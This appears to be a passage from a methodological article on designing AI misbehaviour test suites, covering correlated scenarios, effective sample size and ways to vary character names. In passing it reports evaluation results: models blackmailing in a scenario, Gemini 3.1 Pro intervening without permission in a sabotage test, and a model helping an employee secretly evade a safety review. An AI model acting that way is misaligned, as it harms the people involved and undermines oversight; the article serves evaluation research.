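| Within-group correlation | 5 plots, 40 versions each | 10 plots, 20 versions each | 50 plots, 4 versions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 144 | 168 | 194 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 103 | 174 |
| 0.10 | 41 | 69 | 154 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 35 | 114 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Writing more versions of the same five plots doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.05, doubling the suite to 400 scenarios raises the effective sample size from 68 to 81, and no number of extra versions can raise it above 100.

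Nobody seems to have published a within-group correlation for a misbehaviour suite, but one experiment suggests that it could be well above 0.05. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* added three lines to the system prompt of a blackmail scenario, telling the model to use all available information, including personal information. The blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% for Ministral 8B and from 28% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B. If half the scenarios in a suite contained those lines and were otherwise similar, the correlation would be about 0.26 for Ministral and 0.11 for Gemma. The lines push the model unusually hard, but an auditor could easily reuse a passage like that.

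The size of the correction varies widely on ordinary benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the uncertainty in scores on tests that ask several questions about the same passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on one test, as much as removing nearly nine tenths of the questions would, but raised it by only 10% on another.

Five plots are also too few to estimate the correlation well. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard correction, which tends to understate uncertainty with fewer groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated data with related questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

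### The name may be incidental

The formula applies to scenarios with related results, which may not be the scenarios that share a name. If Sarah Chen is a hospital manager in one scenario, a landlord in the next and a coach in a third, the results may be almost independent. A researcher could also replace her name with a different one in each of 40 versions of the battery story, but all 40 would still have the same plot. The name concentration would fall sharply and the suite would look more varied, but the effective sample size would stay the same.

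The hiring experiments support this argument. Morla and colleagues found that differences between applications accounted for 77% to 100% of the variance in scores, while differences between groups of names accounted for at most 0.74%. They warn that this comparison understates the importance of names, because they deliberately chose applications that differed a lot.

Repeated names may still be a useful warning, because a model that keeps reusing a name may also keep reusing a plot, and names are easier to count than plots. A researcher who finds forty scenarios with a character named Sarah Chen should therefore read all forty before replacing any of them.

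### Varying names and plots separately

To find out whether names or plots affect the results, a researcher can extend the name-only experiment described earlier by writing several plots and running each one with every cast. These made-up misbehaviour rates show what two plots and two casts could reveal:

| What matters | Battery plot, the Chens | Battery plot, other names | Invoice plot, the Chens | Invoice plot, other names |
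|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the plot | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Only the names | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| The names, but only in one plot | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A real experiment would need many more plots and casts, and repeated runs of each combination to measure random variation.

Testing every name with every plot matters because their effects are easy to confuse. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points because their names were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Similarly, the name Marcus Chen could appear to increase misbehaviour in a test suite if every programmer has that name and the plots about programmers are the most likely to prompt it.

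If the names make a difference, comparing names matched for sex and ethnicity would show whether the cause is the name itself or the group it suggests. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, includes such a comparison, changing a patient's name from Keisha to Aaliyah, both names common among Black women.

A name can also affect what the auditor writes. An auditor might write a blunter email for Denise Kowalczyk than for Sarah Chen, and swapping names in the finished text would miss this. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) uses a design that can separate a name's effect on the writer from its effect on the reader. It generates text from evidence with real or anonymised names, then shows each text with real or fictional names. An auditor could likewise write one scenario for Sarah and another for Denise, and the target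 could receive each version with either name.

Comparing more casts also widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates, even if names have no effect. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an early draft. They divided the gap across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs and took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial bias, although chance alone would give about 2.25.

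### What published misbehaviour suites report

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, some generated with Bloom and Petri. People reviewed the generated scenarios for realism, difficulty and relevance to the behaviour being tested. The main text doesn't describe any control for repeated names or any adjustment for related scenarios. It reports that 216 of the 276 pairs of models differed significantly, a count that could be too high if many scenarios share plots.

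Lynch and colleagues ran one fixed sabotage scenario 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 99%. The researchers explain that this interval shows how much the rate might change in another 20 runs. It doesn't cover other plots or casts, so it can't show how often Gemini would sabotage work in general.

Kaur reviewed nine safety documents published by AI developers, and none reported the correlation between related test results.

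Shared names and plots may distort comparisons between models less than they distort the rate reported for a single model. If a plot raises every target's misbehaviour rate by ten points, the differences between targets stay the same. Similarly, Miller recommends comparing two models question by question to remove some of the variation caused by easy and hard questions. But a plot can affect one model much more than another. Lynch and colleagues developed their sabotage scenario mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn against using the results to rank models.

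The method of Karvonen and colleagues may be the easiest way to start measuring the effect of names. They have used it on prompts from Petri, at a cost of about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one investigation, they asked why a model had helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review, and traced the behaviour to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A researcher could test the effect of changing the employee's name in the same way, but with 30 responses per version, the test would reliably detect only a large effect.

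## How can scenario writers get more varied names?

Scenario writers can get much more varied names by taking the final choice away from the model. In the best-tested method, the model generates several sets of names, and a program favours the sets whose names have appeared least often. Drawing names from a civil registry is simpler and may work just as well, but nobody seems to have compared the two. Asking the model to avoid clichéd names doesn't help.

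Most of the evidence comes from short stories, so it is more about characters like Elara than finance directors like Marcus Chen. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on company names or misbehaviour scenarios.

### Eight strategies compared

Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried eight strategies for naming characters, with about 200 stories for each combination of strategy and model configuration. When the models chose freely, the chance that two characters shared a name averaged about 7.0% across all 20 configurations. The second column shows how each strategy changed that figure, in percentage points.

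| Strategy | Change in collision probability | Share of characters with the most common name | English names found in the US registry | Tokens, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (the model chooses freely) | – | 20.9% | 52.2% | 1 |
| Ask the model to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 22.8% | 45.6% | – |
| Ban the model's 20 most common names | −5.1 | 7.9% | 20.2% | 1.3 |
| Write with placeholders, then choose names | −4.3 | 10.2% | 39.1% | 3.0 |
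| Have a reviewer model reject overused names | −6.0 | 5.0% | 37.7% | 2.8 |
| Speculative naming, no penalty | −6.2 | – | 42.7% | – |
| Speculative naming, moderate penalty | −6.5 | 3.4% | 44.0% | 3.3 |
| Speculative naming, strict | −6.7 | 2.6% | 43.7% | 3.3 |

(The third column leaves out Llama 3.3 70B.)

Asking models to avoid clichés made names slightly more repetitive in 13 of the 20 configurations. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −0.5 to +2.6 points, so the request may not make names more repetitive overall, but there is no sign that it makes them more varied. One possible reason is that a model may be unable to identify which of the names it produces are clichés.

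The reviewer works much better. It lists the names in a finished story, checks them against a running count, and sends the story back for a rewrite if a name has come up more than three times for that model or in more than 1% of all stories. It can do this up to three times, so token use is hard to predict, ranging from 470 to 16,885 tokens per story.

### Hemlock and Fitzwilliam

Banning a name can make a model's names more repetitive, because the model doesn't choose evenly among the rest. Suppose a model picks Sarah with probability 0.5, Elena with 0.3 and Denise with 0.2. If a researcher bans Sarah and the other two keep their relative odds, Elena's probability rises to 0.6 and Denise's to 0.4. The collision probability then rises from 0.38 to 0.52.

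Real models have many more names to choose from, but they also start repeating other names when their favourites are banned, though on a smaller scale. After Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned Gemma 3 27B's 20 favourite names, including Tiber and Elara, the model named 44 characters Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. Ministral 3 14B went from naming 30 characters Elias to naming 42 Veyra.

The ban displaced some of the repetition from familiar names to new ones. It cut the part of the collision probability that comes from familiar names from 0.0703 to 0.0021, but the part from new names rose from about 0.002 to 0.0142, the highest for any strategy. Llama 3.3 70B became more repetitive overall. It rarely used names without the list of forbidden ones, but with the list it produced 78 characters named Zorvath and 73 named Zephyrine.

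When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested ban lists, repetition of familiar names fell by 6.8 percentage points and repetition of new ones rose by 1.2. The rise offset less than a fifth of the fall, yet they conclude that ban lists move repetition to other names rather than remove it.

The new names are also less realistic, which is a bigger problem. The share of English names found in the US registry fell from 52.2% to 20.2%, and the German share fell from 42.7% to 8.7%. Readers would notice a finance director called Zorvath sooner than a repeated name like Sarah Chen. A model writing about an office might choose more ordinary replacements, but nobody seems to have tested this.

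### Speculative naming, step by step

Speculative naming takes its name from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Here, a model drafts names and a program checks how often they have appeared before. It works as follows:

1. The model writes the story with a numbered placeholder for each character.
2. It proposes five sets of names to fill the placeholders and states a probability for each set.
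3. The program gives each name a score. It looks up the name's share of characters in the model's earlier, unguided stories and its share in the current run, and uses the larger of the two. The scores of the names in a set add up to the score of the set.
4. The program picks one set at random, with lower odds for sets with higher scores.
5. It fills in the placeholders and adds the chosen names to the count for the current run.

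If the model gives set i a probability p̂ᵢ and the set has a score of sᵢ, the probability of picking it is

P(i) = p̂ᵢ exp(−λsᵢ) / Σⱼ p̂ⱼ exp(−λsⱼ).

The penalty λ sets how strongly past use counts against a name. Suppose the model is choosing between two names, Elara with a probability of 0.7 and Denise with a probability of 0.3. Elara has a score of 0.20 because a fifth of the model's earlier characters had that name, and Denise has a score of 0 because the model has never used it. At a penalty of 10, Elara's weight is 0.7 × e⁻², or about 0.095, and Denise's is still 0.3. Dividing each weight by their sum gives Elara a probability of about 24% and Denise about 76%. With no penalty, the probabilities would stay at 70% and 30%, and at a penalty of 20, Elara's would fall to about 4%.

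The strict version replaces the formula with a cutoff. The program takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 0.02. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest score.

Excluding Llama, the average collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.8% with no penalty, 0.5% with a penalty of 10, and 0.4% with the strict version, a 95% reduction. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works through an ordinary paid interface.

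### Why asking for several sets helps

Most of the improvement comes before the program applies any penalty. Placeholders alone removed about 61% of the repetition. Adding five candidate sets with probabilities, still without a penalty, brought the reduction to about 88%.

Asking a model for several candidates with their probabilities is called verbalized sampling, a prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed to counter mode collapse. They argue that a model asked for one answer gives the most typical one, but that if it is asked for several answers with probabilities, the most typical reply is a spread of answers closer to the variety it learned in pre-training.

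In one example, the model had to continue a story that began "Without a goodbye". The three ordinary continuations shown all start with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. With verbalized sampling, the model wrote about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses at work. Across creative writing tasks, the method raised a measure of variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level, and larger models gained more. A writer can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

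The model may not need to state probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers at once, or worse. Asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers without stating probabilities and 87.2% with them. A scenario writer could therefore start by asking for the names of fifty finance directors in one list, so that the earlier names are in the model's context when it writes each new one.

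A list helps only within one request. When speculative naming had no penalty, Elara stayed Qwen 3.5 9B's most common name throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9 to 12% of characters. With the penalty on, Elara soon disappeared and Kaelen became the most common name, at 4 to 6%. Auditors working in parallel would need to share one count to get this benefit.

### How far to trust the 95%

Part of the reduction is guaranteed, as Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge, because a rule that rejects overused names is bound to produce fewer of them. They put more weight on the findings that new names repeated less than under the ban list or the reviewer, and that the names were almost as realistic as those the models chose freely. But that is a low standard for realism, since more than half of the English names under the strict rule were missing from the US registry. The most common were Elowen and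 Kaelen, which would seem out of place in a scenario about an accounts department.

The 95% figure also counts full names. Speculative naming gave about two fifths of the characters a surname, far more than at baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced eight characters called Kaelen Voss, eight called Kaelen Thorne and five called Kaelen Vane. On first names alone, the strict version's collision probability is 1.0%, a reduction of roughly 86%, and the reviewer's is 1.1%.

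Surnames may also have let some names past the program. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say in one place that the program scores only first names, and in another that it scores complete names, so a model can reuse a first name by adding a surname. Gemini's 21 Kaelens fit the second account better. Anyone adapting the method for office scenarios, where nearly everyone has a surname, should score first names and surnames separately.

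A small reader study was inconclusive about whether the names seem natural. Three people, including the paper's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. In the 12 pairs comparing the strict version with the baseline, the majority preferred the strict version's names six times and the baseline's twice, with four ties. On creativity, the baseline won seven of the ten comparisons that weren't tied. Chance could explain both results.

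The method may need adjusting for small test suites. The count for the current run has no effect until it includes more than 50 named characters, and before then only the model's earlier stories count against a name. A suite of 50 scenarios with one character each would never reach that point, while a suite with three characters each would reach it after 17 scenarios.

Token use is a smaller concern. Speculative naming used 3.3 times as many tokens as the baseline, but a short story needs only about 800 tokens. An audit with a target and a judge uses far more, so naming would probably add a smaller proportion to the total.

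### Drawing names from outside the model

A program can also choose the names without a language model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues used civil registries only to check whether names were real, so they have no results for this approach, but its repetition rate can be estimated from the registries. Two American babies born in 2008 had at most a 0.7% chance of sharing a first name, as calculated earlier. A program that drew from the list of those babies' names in proportion to each name's frequency would repeat first names at the same rate, slightly lower than the 1.0% for strict speculative naming. Every first name would also be real. Spanish names would repeat more often, as they do among real people.

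A name should suit a character's age as well as their country. For example, someone given a fashionable name at birth in 2008 is too young to be a finance director. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) describes how researchers created artificial records of Australians. They drew surnames from a list of 384,370, in proportion to frequency, and first names from the 100 most popular for the person's sex and year of birth. They wanted longer lists of first names, because these gave them only 297 different boys' names and 377 girls' names for births from 1952 to 2015.

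Drawing first names and surnames separately can produce unlikely combinations. Matching them by ethnic group helps, but *Behind the Mask* (2022) points out that the usual groups are too broad. The category "Asian and Pacific Islander", for instance, covers both Pakistani and Native Hawaiian names.

Detailed rules can help a model write more plausible lists of names. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) has a model write 30 names at a time, half male and half female, for adults born between 1970 and 2000. Each surname must fit the country of the first name, and no surname may appear twice. The prompt also requires names that a recruiter would immediately link to one ethnic group, which could lead to stereotyped characters in an ordinary scenario.

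Scenario writers can also use ready-made tools. NVIDIA's *Person Sampling in Data Designer* describes two options. The first uses Faker, a software library that generates names and addresses for a chosen country without trying to match its population. The second draws from Nemotron-Personas, a collection of artificial people based on census data, which researchers can filter by age, sex and other details. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA*, the American set has six million people, with 970,000 different full names and more than 560 occupations.

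The tool chooses a person's age, sex, education, occupation and location together, using correlations from official statistics, and a language model then writes the person's background. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains that choosing these details separately could produce a three-year-old surgeon with a 30-year marriage. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA already uses these generated people as simulated users when it trains models to work with tools, a role close to an auditor's. Both sources are NVIDIA's descriptions of its own product, and neither reports how often names repeat.

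Matching names to occupations realistically isn't always desirable. If most of a country's finance directors are men, most of those in the test suite will be too. For a controlled comparison, it would be better to assign names to roles at random.

### Avoiding real people

Names from a registry can easily belong to real people. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* states that nothing in its data is tied to a real person, but an artificial person can still share a name with a real one.

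*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) shows one way to lower the risk of using a real person's name. The researcher shuffled the first names and surnames of American voters within each racial category and kept combinations that matched nobody in the voter files. Gemini 3.0 Flash inferred the category from these names at least as accurately as from real ones, so shuffling preserved what the names suggest about ethnicity. A shuffled name could still match someone who isn't in those files.

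Unlike a common name such as Sarah Miller, an unusual full name in a fraud scenario might point to one real person. Researchers should therefore search for the name, job and employer before publishing transcripts.

### Getting the names into a test

The simplest method is to write the names into the seed instruction. Anthropic may have done this when it added varied names to the seeds for Petri 2.0. A program could pick eight names for each scenario and tell the auditor to use the spare ones for anyone it introduces later. The auditor might still invent others, so the researcher should search the transcripts for names that weren't on the list.

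Placeholders keep the names from influencing what the auditor writes, because the names are added after the text is written. They suit Bloom, where a model finishes each scenario description before the test begins. In Petri, a program would have to replace the placeholders in every message before the target received it, and use the same names throughout the conversation.

### Retraining and changes to sampling

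Researchers who can retrain the auditor can make particular names less likely. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduced final token preference optimization, which trains a model on a single choice at the end of an unfinished text. In the paper's example, where the text stops after "Once upon a time, Princess", training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises the scores of "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training stops widening the gap once the alternatives are far enough ahead, and it keeps the scores of other words close to their original values.

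This training removed 83 to 92% of the banned words and phrases from Gemma 3 12B's writing, with little loss of quality. It removed only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B's writing, because Paech and colleagues had to limit the training to avoid damaging the model.

Names that aren't on the list can still repeat. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 27B with this training. Its collision probability was 4.4%, about half that of the original, but Tiber was still its most common name. When they also banned its 20 most common names, it named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

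Paech and colleagues also offer a sampler that leaves the model unchanged. When a banned name appears, the sampler goes back to the name's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. At full strength, it removed every banned phrase, but it cut writing speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000. A list of a few dozen names should slow writing much less. Using the sampler requires access to the model's token probabilities, and retraining requires the model's weights, which companies don't release for models like Claude.

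Other methods aim for variety in general. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model on a varied set of correct answers and adds random noise to its internal representation of the prompt, but the reported gains are in maths and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as a source of variety and needs no special access. Neither paper reports results for names.

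### Varying the plot

None of the naming strategies makes a model write a different plot. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how similar the stories were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. Speculative naming with a penalty of 10 lowered the average similarity by only 0.013. Mozo Quesada and colleagues don't treat this drop as evidence of more varied plots, since changing the names itself affects the measure.

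Giving the model something specific to write about had a larger effect. Average similarity was 0.271 when each story had to include five given things and 0.312 when it didn't. Without them, asking the model to avoid clichés lowered the figure only to 0.309. Verbalized sampling may help more if the model proposes whole stories rather than names. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people rated how much two stories differed on a scale from 1 to 4, and verbalized sampling raised the average from 2.74 to 3.06.

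A scenario writer could do something similar by asking for a list of possible incidents, such as a failed battery test, a forged invoice or a missing safety certificate, and writing a separate seed for each. The writer can then take the names from a registry.
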